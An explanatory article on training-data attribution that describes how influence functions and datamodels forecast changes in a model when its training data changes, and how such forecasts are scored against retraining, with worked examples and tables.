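# Forecasting how a model changes when its training data changes: influence functions, datamodels and related estimators

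## The question: what would the model do if its training data changed?

Training-data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributes to something a trained model does. Its most demanding form is predicting, without retraining the model, how its behaviour would differ if the training data changed in a specific way, for example if a thousand documents were dropped or others were counted twice. Influence functions and datamodels are two families of methods for making such forecasts. People can use them to find the data behind a fault, decide what to train on, or work out what an author's books contributed to a commercial product. Forecasts of single numbers have been nearly exact in controlled experiments, but forecasts of a language model's broad tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, have been much less accurate.

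### Training as a function of the data

A modern model is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values are set by training. A large language model has billions of them. For each training example, a loss measures how badly the model does with its current parameters. A language model's loss is high when it assigns a low probability to the word that comes next. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the training objective as the average of these losses over the training set. The gradient of the loss lists its slope for each parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each training step computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Training repeats this many thousands of times with different batches.

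Language models are usually trained in more than one stage. Pretraining uses a huge body of general text and supplies much of the model's knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model further on a far smaller set of example prompts and responses. The most important difference for forecasting is cost, since a developer can often afford to repeat a fine-tuning run but can rarely afford to repeat pretraining.

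Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the whole process as one function. Take a pool of *n* possible training examples and give each a weight, so that a list of weights **w** describes a dataset. A weight of 1 is ordinary inclusion, 0 leaves the example out, and 2 doubles its loss during training. (Adding an example fits the same scheme: its weight goes from 0 to 1.) A learning algorithm *A* turns the weights into trained parameters, and everything about training other than the data, such as the size of the steps, counts as part of *A*. A measurement function φ then turns the trained parameters into a single number, the measured quantity, which might be the loss on one test example. Chained together,

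f(**w**) = φ(A(**w**)).

A forecast is a second function, cheap to compute, whose value stays close to f(**w**) for the datasets someone cares about.

Having to measure behavior as a single number is a restriction. To measure whether a model "refuses harmful requests", someone must choose a set of prompts and a scoring rule, and that choice can change the answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* with a simple classifier of clothing images. They kept the data change and the training update fixed, but switched the measured quantity from the loss on a test image to the raw score for a class. This significantly changed the ranking of the training images by influence, even though they had computed every effect exactly.

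Training twice on the same data usually gives somewhat different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. So f(**w**) must be defined as either an average over many runs or the result of one run with its random choices fixed.

### Why not just retrain?

For linear regression, f(**w**) has an explicit formula. For nearly every other model, finding its value means training on the reweighted data and measuring the result.

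The number of retraining runs needed grows quickly with the size of the training set. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) studied image generators trained on 256 and on 1,024 images of handwritten digits. They trained one model for each omitted image and one on each full set, 1,282 in all. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) pretrained a language model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text. Leaving out each passage in turn would take 365 million pretraining runs. That covers only removals of one passage at a time, and the number of possible subsets of the passages has about 110 million digits.

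Researchers therefore retrain the model for a small sample of changes and use the results to check their forecasts. They have to estimate the effects of all other changes.

### A forecast worked by hand

In a small example, the training set is the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the model is their mean, 4. Computing the mean counts as training because the mean is the value of the model's single parameter that minimises the sum of squared distances to the data. The measured quantity, f, is the parameter itself. If each number has a weight, f(**w**) is the weighted sum of the numbers divided by the sum of the weights.

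When all the weights are 1, the derivative of the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with respect to the weight of a number *x* is (*x* − 4)/5. For the 10, this is (10 − 4)/5 = 1.2, so a small cut in its weight lowers the mean by about 1.2 times the cut. This rate is the influence function of the example. If the rate stayed the same down to a weight of zero, removing the 10 would lower the mean to 4 − 1.2 = 2.8. The true mean of the remaining numbers is 2.5.

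Now drop the 4 as well. Its derivative is (4 − 4)/5 = 0, so the forecast remains 2.8. The true answer is 2.

| Change to the data | Forecast | True mean | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the weight of the 10 to 0.9 | 3.88 | 3.878 | 0.002 |
| Cut the weight of the 10 to 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.333 | 0.067 |
| Drop the 10 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Drop the 4 and the 10 | 2.8 | 2 | 0.8 |

The gap is first-order error, which comes from using only the first derivative. Removing the 10 takes away its contribution to the mean and also gives each remaining number more weight. The forecast leaves out the second effect because it still divides by five when only four or three numbers remain. For the mean, the predicted change falls short of the true one by the share of the data removed, which is 20% for one number out of five and 40% for two. The error would be negligible if one example out of a million were removed,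 but large if half of them were.

The last row also shows an interaction. Dropping only the 4 leaves the mean at 4, but dropping it after the 10 has been removed lowers the mean from 2.5 to 2. A forecast that adds up individual effects can't account for an example whose effect depends on which others are present.

Li and colleagues found the same growth in error with their clothing classifier. They raised the weight of single training images by larger and larger amounts, refitted the model each time, and compared the true ranking of the images with the ranking predicted from the derivative at the starting point. Agreement fell as the change in weight grew. Their model's training objective has a single minimum, so the derivative can be computed to high accuracy. For a neural network, the derivative is usually an estimate too, most often from a formula that involves the Hessian (the matrix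 of second derivatives of the training loss), so the forecast can be wrong both because the derivative is inaccurate and because the change in weight is large.

### Resemblance and dependence

Removing the 4 leaves the output unchanged, even though the 4 equals the output. Removing the 10, which is the least similar of the five numbers to the output, changes it most. A search for similar training examples would correctly rank the 4 first, but that ranking would not show how removing an example changes the output.

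The term "attribution" makes this easy to miss because it names two separate techniques: generating citations that support an output, and tracing the output to the training data. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out this distinction in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*.

Similarity between a training example and an output is an unreliable guide to the effect of removing that example, because the effect also depends on how poorly the model fits the example and how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed that both factors matter in a simple classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so a score based on raw pixel overlap and the labels counts every training 7 as helpful for recognising a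 new 7, but many of them were harmful. One training 7 differed so much from the test image, in the features the classifier used, that including it made the classifier less confident of the right answer.

Li and colleagues prove that a similarity score equals the effect of one small update to a model's last layer, with all earlier layers frozen and the training example's label ignored. The score therefore does measure the effect of a change, but that change is very different from deleting the example and retraining the model.

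Chang and colleagues tested how well two methods find sentences that state a fact, and how well they find sentences that make the model more likely to get it right. For 5,415 facts, they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences with BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, and with TrackStar, their own gradient-based method. BM25 ranked a sentence stating the fact in its top ten for 77% of the facts, compared with 50% for TrackStar. They then gave the 8-billion-parameter model one extra training step on each sentence found. TrackStar's sentences raised the probability of the right answer by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.41% for BM25's and 0.52% for sentences already labelled as stating the fact. Adding a step at the end of training may not show what would happen if the sentence had been left out from the start, and the test favours TrackStar, which computes its scores from gradients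 at that same final point. Despite these limits, the test showed that the sentence a person would cite for a fact was often not the one that most affected the model's answer.

Actual removal gives a similar result. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on Wikipedia and identified facts it had learned. They then deleted every sentence that named both entities in such a fact (Warsaw and Poland, say), along with sentences naming only one of them if that name was not too common, and trained again. Accuracy on the 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus fell by 3.2 points, from 20.5%, a much smaller drop than a reader of the deleted sentences would have expected. A second model, trained on a different corpus, lost 3.7 points from 18.8%. Some answers improved. With Warsaw gone as a competitor, for example, the model could pick Prague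 as the Czech capital, which it had failed to do before. The study used a single random seed, so chance may account for some of the individual gains and losses, but the overall drop was small on both corpora.

As an image generator's training set grows, an output's resemblance to a training image becomes a less reliable sign that the output depends on that image. Dai and Gifford built generators from parts, each trained on a different portion of the images. They could delete every part trained on a given picture or artist and produce, without retraining, the image that the generator would have made had that material been left out. As the training sets grew from 256 to 162,770 images, the largest change that any single omission could cause shrank. Dai and Gifford also matched an output to its nearest training image, omitted that image, and generated again from the same random noise. With more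 training data, the new output more often still matched the missing image. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) gave the example that an output might still look like a Picasso even if all of Picasso's work were removed.

The forecast is still possible. For an image of that kind, the correct forecast is that any single omission would change almost nothing. A ranking by similarity can't show this, because it always has a top entry, whether or not removing that entry would change the image. The result covers leaving out one picture, one person or one artist at a time, so we can infer little from it about leaving out a whole school of painters.

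### From robust statistics to datamodels

The arithmetic of the mean example is old. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied "essentially the first derivative of an estimator", where an estimator is any rule that turns a sample into a number. The derivative shows how sensitive the estimator is to bad observations, which were the concern at the time. If the 10 were mistyped as 100, the mean would jump from 4 to 22, but a trimmed mean that discards the largest and smallest values would stay at 3.

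Koh and Liang brought the idea to modern machine learning in 2017, treating training examples as the observations and the loss on a test example as the number to explain. They tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits by removing the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects, one at a time, and retraining after each removal. The predictions closely matched the actual changes. Their derivation assumes that the training loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks. *Data Attribution at Scale*, a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes the task as a classic statistical problem, "weighted refitting", whose classical solutions work poorly when applied directly to large models.

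Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, instead learned f from examples. They trained image classifiers on random subsets of a dataset, recorded the measured quantity for each one, and fitted a linear function that predicts it from the list of images included. This method needs no assumption about the shape of the loss, but it requires training many models. They trained 300,000 on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and each took 17 seconds on a single graphics processor. Chang and colleagues rule the approach out for pretraining a large language model, where even one run is expensive.

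## Stating a forecast and scoring it against retraining

Retraining can show that a forecast is wrong only if the forecast specifies the change to the data, the quantity being measured, and whether it predicts the result of one training run or the average over many.

### The change and the measured quantity

Removing, adding and reweighting examples are all changes to the weights **w** in f(**w**). Rewriting an example is also a change to **w** if the pool holds both versions, because the old version's weight drops to 0 and the new version's rises to 1.

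A change to the training data can cover one example, a random fraction of the set, or a group chosen for a reason, such as every document by one author. Removing one example from a large set usually has an effect much smaller than the ordinary differences between training runs, so it is hard to measure. Removing a random half has a large effect but leaves about half of every kind of material, whereas removing a chosen group can take out nearly all of one kind. Removing a chosen group is often the change a developer or rights holder cares about, and it is also the case where the effects of individual examples are most likely to overlap.

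Removing data can also change the training procedure. If a run makes a fixed number of passes over the data, deleting a quarter of the examples also removes a quarter of the training steps. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents a compressed way of storing gradients for influence estimates, points out that any comparison with the full-data model then includes the effect of this lost training. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, kept the number of steps constant, so each remaining example was used more often. In Ilyas and Engstrom's formulation, an example with weight 0 leaves an empty place in its batch, and every other example keeps its position. These procedures can produce different models from the same remaining data, so forecasters have to specify which procedure their forecast is for.

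Researchers usually measure the loss on one test example. For classifiers, they often use the log-odds of the correct class, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model gives to that class. The log-odds keep changing when *p* is close to 1, where the loss is almost flat.

### One run or the average of many

A seed is the starting number for a computer's random-number generator, and it fixes the random choices in a training run. An average-run forecast predicts E[f(**w**)], the mean result over seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a forecast f̂(**w**) into two parts:

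E[(f̂(**w**) − f(**w**))²] = (f̂(**w**) − E[f(**w**)])² + E[(f(**w**) − E[f(**w**)])²]

The first term is the reducible error, the squared distance between the forecast and the true mean. The second is the irreducible error, the variance between runs, which no forecast based on the data alone can lower. Suppose five runs on the same reduced dataset give losses of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. Their mean is 2.0 and their variance is 0.02. A forecast of 2.1 has a mean squared error of 0.03, of which 0.01 is reducible, while a forecast of 2.0 would still have an error of 0.02.

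A single-model forecast keeps the seed of the original run. f(**w**) is then a single number, so the irreducible error is zero and a perfect forecast is possible in principle. Ilyas and Engstrom proposed this as a separate goal because people often want to know how some data affected an existing model. A team planning its next run instead needs a forecast of the average over seeds. Averaging perfect single-model forecasts over many seeds would give a perfect average-run forecast, but the average isn't enough to work out how any particular model would have turned out.

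### Forecasting the spread of outcomes

Two datasets can give the same average result while one of them produces much more variable models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore forecast the whole distribution of outcomes over random seeds. They train several models on the full data and estimate how the data change would have shifted each one's outcome. The shifted outcomes serve as a sample of what retraining would produce. Comparing them with the original outcomes gives the predicted change in the mean or variance, as well as the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values of one distribution have to move to turn it into the other.

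In a small curve-fitting problem, different training points had the largest effect on the mean prediction and on the distribution of predictions across retrained models. Removing the point with the largest effect on the distribution moved the mean only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more. In an experiment on handwritten digits, removing the training images that were predicted to increase the variance between runs did reduce that variance when the models were retrained.

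They also measured how much the ranking depends on which effect is used. They made 20 datasets, each missing a random tenth of the examples, trained 50 models on each, and ranked the datasets by how much the results changed. The top 10% by mean effect and the top 10% by Wasserstein distance overlapped by 47% on concrete-strength data and by 54% on digits. For mean and variance, the overlaps were 8% and 11%, about what chance would give. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, because a variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of roughly 20%, but an accurate forecast of the mean clearly can't replace a forecast of the spread.

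### The linear datamodeling score

The most common test covers only the mean. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) because the existing tests were subjective, too expensive or tied to one application. It applies to any method that gives each training example a number for its effect on the measured quantity. The steps are:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, often half of the full set.
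2. Train a model on each subset and record the measured quantity for one test example, preferably averaging over several seeds.
3. For each subset, add up the method's numbers for the examples in it. The sum is the prediction.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results. It is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.
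5. Repeat the calculation for other test examples, using the same trained models, and average the correlations.

Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 trained models were enough for a stable estimate. Adding up the numbers in the third step assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. Influence functions already make this assumption because they use only first derivatives.

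Here is a small illustration with five subsets and one test example. The measured quantity is the change in loss compared with the full-data model.

| Subset | Predicted change | Actual change | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.01 | +0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +0.02 | +0.03 | 2 | 3 |
| C | +0.03 | +0.02 | 3 | 2 |
| D | +0.04 | +0.04 | 4 | 4 |
| E | +0.05 | +0.05 | 5 | 5 |

With *m* subsets and no ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*m*(*m*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a subset's two ranks. Only the ranks of B and C differ, by one place each, so Σ*d*² = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

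### How training noise caps the score

Even a perfect average-run forecast scores below 1 when the "actual" results come from a handful of runs, because those results contain noise that the forecast can't match. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe the loss with a classical formula:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

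R is the number of runs per subset. The noise-to-signal ratio λ is the variance between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance of the mean result between subsets. Noise that is independent of the forecast lowers the correlation because it increases the variance of the results without changing their covariance with the forecast. The formula is exact for the Pearson correlation, and the rank correlation shrinks in much the same way.

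Vary and colleagues estimated λ for three models, each trained many times on random halves of its data. Putting their median values into the formula gives the highest correlation that a perfect forecast could expect:

| Model and data | λ | One run per subset | Five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on QNLI, a question-answering dataset | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
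| GPT-2, a language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The runs of the two language models started from the same pretrained parameters, which probably explains why they differed less. A score of 0.45 with one run per subset would be close to the maximum for the image classifier but poor for BERT. Published scores are therefore hard to compare unless papers also report the number of runs and an estimate of the noise.

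More runs raise the ceiling but take more compute. A less demanding method is to train two models per subset, estimate the noise from the difference between them, and subtract it from the observed variance. In these three settings, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-run score at the same accuracy with two to five times fewer training runs. Using few subsets also biases the rank correlation, usually towards zero, and averaging over more test examples doesn't remove the bias. With a correction for this bias, 32 subsets gave as accurate an estimate for the image classifier as 96 did without the correction.

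The share of data removed also affects the score. If the effects of removing examples add up, the variance in results between random subsets is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction removed. This variance is about 25 times smaller for *p* = 1% than for *p* = 50%, so the same training noise worsens the score far more. The effects of larger deletions are easier to measure, but larger deletions are further from the small changes for which first-derivative forecasts are accurate. Fixing the seed avoids most of this trade-off, which is one reason single-model tests can use deletions of 1%.

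### What a high score leaves untested

If every prediction in the five-subset example were multiplied by ten, the predictions would run from +0.1 to +0.5. The ranks and the correlation of 0.9 would stay the same, but the average absolute error would rise from 0.004 to 0.27. Someone who used those forecasts to decide whether a deletion was worthwhile would be badly misled. In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the forecasts of two widely used estimators before plotting them beside the true losses, because the originals had the wrong order of magnitude. Mlodozeniec and colleagues had the same problem with an approximate Hessian and corrected its scale without retraining, which left the ordinary LDS unchanged.

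The score is also computed separately for each test example before averaging. A method can therefore score well even if it can't predict which of two test examples a deletion would affect more.

Testing a forecast on random deletions gives only weak evidence of how it will do on targeted ones. Suppose a training set has 10,000 documents, 100 of which cover the same subject, and models are retrained on random halves of it. A typical half contains about 50 of the 100, and nearly all halves contain between 35 and 65. The chance of drawing a half with none of them is less than one in 10³⁰. If any 20 of those documents are enough for a model to learn the subject, the results will barely depend on how many are present, and a forecast of "no effect" will score well but fail completely when someone removes all 100.

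The score doesn't measure how well a method forecasts the effect of adding new examples, because every subset in the test comes from the original training set. The test also uses only weights of 0 and 1, so a forecast that ranks the effects of deletions correctly may still be wrong about what happens when a developer gives a source five times its usual weight.

### Other tests against retraining

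The most direct way to test a forecast of a single example's effect is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training again, and comparing the change with the forecast. In *dattri*, a software library for comparing attribution methods, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) did this 5,000 times for each of two models that classify digits. All the methods they tested did better than chance on the simple linear classifier. None worked well on the other model, a small neural network, though several did better than chance on the LDS for that network.

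Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out testing is "not broken, just noisy", so such results may not mean that the methods can't forecast individual effects in neural networks. When they trained a small network on the concrete data, the correlation was near zero for individual runs but approached 90% once they averaged each result over hundreds of seeds. The forecasts therefore contained real information, at least for a small network and an estimator that follows the steps of training.

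Using the same seeds with and without the deleted example reduces the noise, because part of the randomness cancels. *LoRIF* does this with GPT-2, using 1,024 training sequences and 50 examples to delete. The experiment took 2,550 training runs: for each of 50 seeds, one run on the full data and 50 runs that each left out one example. The paired runs shared their initial parameters and batches. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.36 for one method and 0.40 for another. Both values are clearly above zero, but without an estimate of the remaining noise, one can't tell how much of the gap from a perfect correlation of 1 is due to errors in the forecasts.

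Removing the top-ranked examples has a larger effect. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes one version as a brittleness test, in which researchers choose a test example that the model classifies correctly, delete the training examples ranked as most helpful to it, and retrain to see whether the answer flips. This is closer to the targeted deletions that people want to make. A flip can confirm that the group matters, but it gives little information about whether the predicted size of the effect was right. A noisy method is also most likely to have overestimated the effects of the examples it ranks highest.

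The mean absolute error and the root mean squared error test the size of a predicted change directly, in the units of the measured quantity. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses squared-error measures alongside the LDS because the LDS evaluates only sums of individual effects, while the paper's models also include interactions between groups. An error of 0.01 in the loss is excellent if deletions typically change the loss by 0.5 but useless if they change it by 0.005, so the natural reference point is the error of a forecast that always predicts no change.

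Some researchers skip retraining and test whether a method can find mislabelled examples. Park and colleagues warn that results on such tasks may depend too much on the details of the task. In experiments by Deng, Li and colleagues, for example, a method that compares the directions of two gradients beat chance on the LDS but couldn't detect wrong labels, because it gives every example the same score for its effect on itself.

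### Baselines and repeated seeds

Deleting almost any large group of examples changes a model, so a big change after a targeted deletion doesn't show that the examples were well chosen. In another experiment in *LoRIF*, deleting the top-ranked 25% of about 233,000 training sequences raised GPT-2's perplexity on ten test passages by 13.1. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) Part of that rise came from training for a quarter fewer steps. Deleting the top 25% ranked by a second method raised perplexity by 12.7. Both deletions were the same size, so the 0.4 difference reflects the choice of sequences, but it is tiny compared with either rise.

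A random-removal baseline measures how much of the change comes from deleting that amount of data, regardless of which examples are deleted. If deleting 1,000 chosen examples raises a loss by 0.05 and deleting 1,000 random ones raises it by 0.04, only 0.01 of the increase comes from the choice of examples. The baseline should average over several random groups, because one group may happen to contain unusually important examples.

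It takes runs with many seeds to tell whether a loss gap of 0.01 is real. If the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 0.028, nearly three times the gap. With 32 runs on each side, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.005, so the gap is two standard errors. Using the same seeds on both sides can reduce the number of runs needed, but only to the extent that the losses of paired runs are correlated.

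An attribution check that repeats the measurement but not the training gives false confidence, because it leaves out the variation between trained models. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes the same problem in research on making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Researchers often repeated the unlearning step three to ten times but started each time from the same trained model. Forecasts also vary with the training seed, since most methods compute them from a trained model. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes averaging over independently trained models as an effective but compute-intensive remedy, and reports substitutes that cut the training time by up to 80%.

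For models too large to retrain, *LoRIF* uses a version of the one-step test from Chang and colleagues, in which the finished model takes an extra training step on the top-ranked examples. On GPT-2, where the LDS was feasible to compute, the two tests ranked most methods similarly. The main exception was a method that compares the model's internal representations of two texts. This agreement supports using the one-step test to choose between gradient-based methods, but it is much weaker support for a forecast of what a large model would do if it had never seen the data.

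## Forecasting by retraining on many subsets: datamodels

Retraining runs can be used to make forecasts as well as to check them. Ilyas and colleagues treat each run as one data point and fit a function to many runs. The function can then predict the result of a run that hasn't been done.

### The procedure

The forecast is for one target example, such as a single test image. The steps are:

1. Choose a fraction α and draw *m* random subsets of the training set, each containing that fraction of the examples.
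2. Train a model from scratch on each subset.
3. Record the measured quantity for the target example.
4. Fit a linear function that predicts this quantity from the list of included examples.
5. Test the function on further random subsets that played no part in the fit.

If **w**ⱼ is the list of ones and zeros that marks which examples subset *j* includes, the fit chooses an intercept θ₀ and one coefficient θᵢ per training example to minimise

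(1/*m*) Σⱼ (θ₀ + θ·**w**ⱼ − f(**w**ⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ |θᵢ|.

The first term is the average squared error. Each result comes from a single noisy run, but least squares fits the mean, so the fitted model forecasts the average result over runs. The second term penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on only a small part of the training set. On CIFAR-10, a fit to 300,000 runs without the penalty was less accurate than a fit to 10,000 runs with the best value of λ.

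To forecast a deletion, one adds up the coefficients of the deleted examples. The sum is the predicted fall in the measured quantity.

The earlier example, the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, illustrates such a fit. These numbers have ten subsets of three, and a linear function can match all ten means exactly. It starts at 3, subtracts 2/3 if the subset includes the 1 and 1/3 if it includes the 2, and adds 1/3 for the 4 and 7/3 for the 10. Other coefficients fit equally well, but these have the smallest penalty. For the subset 1, 2 and 10, the function gives the true mean, 13/3. For the full set it gives 4.67, although the true mean is 4. It also predicts that dropping the 10 from the full set lowers the mean by 2.33, when the true fall is 1.5. Each number has a smaller effect in the full set because it makes up a fifth of that set, compared with a third of a subset of three.

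The same pool of trained models can be used for every target. Ilyas and colleagues recorded each model's results on all 10,000 test images and all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, then ran a separate regression for each image. When the target was a training image, they used only the models trained without it. They needed to keep only the results and the list of images each model was trained on, but if the models were discarded, a target chosen later would require a new pool.

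### Why the measured quantity is a margin

Ilyas and colleagues measured the correct-class margin, which is the classifier's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin is positive when the classifier's answer is right.

Recording only whether the answer is right discards the model's confidence. It also leaves nothing to fit for the more than 30% of CIFAR-10 test images that the trained models all got right or all got wrong. Least squares works best when the noise around the mean is roughly normal, so Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 models on one subset and tested several candidate quantities for normality, including the margin, the loss and the probability of the correct class. Only the margin passed for most images.

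Fitting to margins instead of right-or-wrong results also improved the forecasts. Ilyas and colleagues tested a simpler estimator, which compares the average result of runs that included an example with the average of runs that left it out. They measured how often its forecasts ranked a run that got an image right above one that got it wrong, where guessing scores 0.5. With 100,000 models, the estimator scored 0.555 when fitted to right-or-wrong results and 0.653 when fitted to margins. Sparse regression on margins scored 0.724.

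Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, offer a reason why effects on a margin add up better than effects on a probability. Suppose the training set contains ten images closely related to a test image, and each one raises the log-odds of the right answer by 1, from −4 with none to 6 with all ten. Deleting one of them lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.993. Ten times that drop is about 0.04, but deleting all ten lowers the probability by 0.98. Each deletion lowers the log-odds by 1, so deleting all ten lowers them by 10.

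### What the subset fraction does to the coefficients

Saunshi and colleagues prove that, without the penalty, a coefficient equals the average effect of adding that example to a random subset containing a fraction α of the others. The coefficients therefore apply to training sets of that size and change with α.

Redundant examples show how large the difference can be. Suppose a group of near-copies raises the margin on a target by 1 as long as at least one copy is present. A copy then has an effect only when all the others are missing, so with *k* copies each coefficient is (1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹. Deleting the whole group from the full set truly lowers the margin by 1. The forecasts would be:

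| Copies in the group | α = 10% | α = 20% | α = 50% | α = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3.28 | 2.05 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 3.87 | 1.34 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

When each subset contains 75% of the training data, the effect of a group of ten copies is almost undetectable because at least one copy is nearly always present. Small subsets make the effect detectable but can overstate its total size. They are also poor for finding examples that matter only in combination. If a prediction needs three particular images, a random 10% subset contains all three about once in a thousand draws, whereas a 75% subset contains them 42% of the time.

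Ilyas and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with groups of known size. Large α gave the best forecasts for rarer features, and small α for more common ones. For one CIFAR-10 test image, the coefficients fitted at α = 10% identified a set of near-duplicates that those fitted at 50% missed. Because no single fraction suits every deletion, they trained separate pools of models at different fractions.

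### How well the forecasts matched new subsets

The experiments used two image collections. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and a model trained on all of it classifies 93% of test images correctly. Functional Map of the World (FMoW) is harder. It consists of satellite images in 62 land-use classes, of which the study used 21,404 for training, and accuracy was only 34%. Ilyas and colleagues trained almost four million models:

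| Fraction of the training set | CIFAR-10 models | FMoW models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | none |
| 20% | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| 75% | 600,000 | 300,000 |

For the main CIFAR-10 test, they drew new random halves of the training set, trained 100 models on each half, and compared the models' average margins with the forecasts. The correlation was above 0.99.

That figure pools all the test images, and some are much easier than others, so a forecast that got only each image's average margin right would already correlate well with the results. But plots for individual images also showed a clear linear relationship, so the forecasts did track the effect of the subset. A stricter measure, the rank correlation for each image averaged over all images, was 0.32 with 100,000 models. Most of the gap between 0.32 and a perfect correlation of 1 is probably due to training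 noise, if the comparison used one run per subset as the regression did. The noise figures that Vary and colleagues reported for a similar classifier imply a ceiling of about 0.48 for a single run.

### Deleting chosen examples

Targeted deletions from the full training set are a harder test than random halves. For 300 CIFAR-10 test images and 100 from FMoW, Ilyas and colleagues deleted between 10 and 1,280 training images and retrained 20 times for each deletion. They chose the images by several criteria, including the largest and most negative coefficients, similarity to the target, and the scores of two competing attribution methods. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in margin was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW. Deleting up to 2,560 images whose coefficients were zero had almost no effect, as predicted.

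They then looked for brittle predictions, which can be overturned by deleting a small number of training images. For each target image, they deleted the 10, 20, 40 or more training images with the largest coefficients, retrained, and estimated how many deletions would bring the average margin below zero. They added 20% to that number as a precaution. When they retrained without that many images, the prediction flipped for about nine in ten of the 300 targets. Each confirmed number is an upper limit, because deleting a smaller set might also flip the prediction.

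Removing roughly 200 to 250 training images chosen for each prediction (at most 0.5% of the training set) flipped half of the CIFAR-10 predictions. Removing fewer than 40 was enough to flip a fifth of them, whereas the best competing method needed more than 600 deletions per prediction to flip a fifth. Mislabelling images was more effective than removing them, and 35 chosen mislabellings were enough to flip half of the predictions.

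The search used retraining to find the flipping point. Ilyas and colleagues also estimated it from the coefficients alone, by counting how many of the largest ones it takes to add up to the target's average margin. These counts correlated strongly with the estimates from retraining.

### Where a linear forecast weakened

For deletions of up to 10,240 images, about a fifth of CIFAR-10's training set, the actual effects scattered more widely around the forecasts, although the overall correlation stayed high. Forecasts also lost some accuracy when Ilyas and colleagues retrained with a larger network than the one used for the fit. A datamodel describes one training procedure, so a developer who changes the architecture can't assume that the coefficients still hold.

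Saunshi and colleagues measured how much of f even the best linear function fails to capture. Their method compares results from pairs of overlapping subsets, so it doesn't require fitting a datamodel. They applied it to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using models trained on random halves of a 10,000-image sample. For almost half of the images, the nonlinear part was less than 10% of the total. The linear fit was much worse for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero.

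Some of that contrast arises because the total is the mean squared margin, which includes the average margin as well as the variation between subsets. An image that models always classify confidently can therefore have a tiny nonlinear share even if the coefficients explain little of that variation. Deleting a few training examples is also most likely to change the model's answers on images near the boundary.

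Language models are a less favourable case for linear datamodels. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* reports an experiment in which a model learned factual associations through fine-tuning. The datamodels took groups of training data as inputs rather than single examples. A linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance on held-out combinations of groups, and one that allowed the effect of a group to depend on which others were present explained 67%.

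### What it costs

The 300,000 CIFAR-10 training runs on half the data took about 1,400 GPU-hours in 2022, or a little over a week on a machine with eight GPUs. Both datasets needed six or seven runs per training example when each run used half the data.

A linear function has one unknown coefficient per example, so in general the number of runs must grow in proportion to the size *N* of the training set. With ten times as many examples, there would be ten times as many runs, each taking ten times as long, so the total compute would increase a hundredfold. Sparsity considerably reduces the number of runs needed. Saunshi and colleagues note that if only *S* examples matter to a target, the number of runs need only grow in proportion to *S* log *N*.

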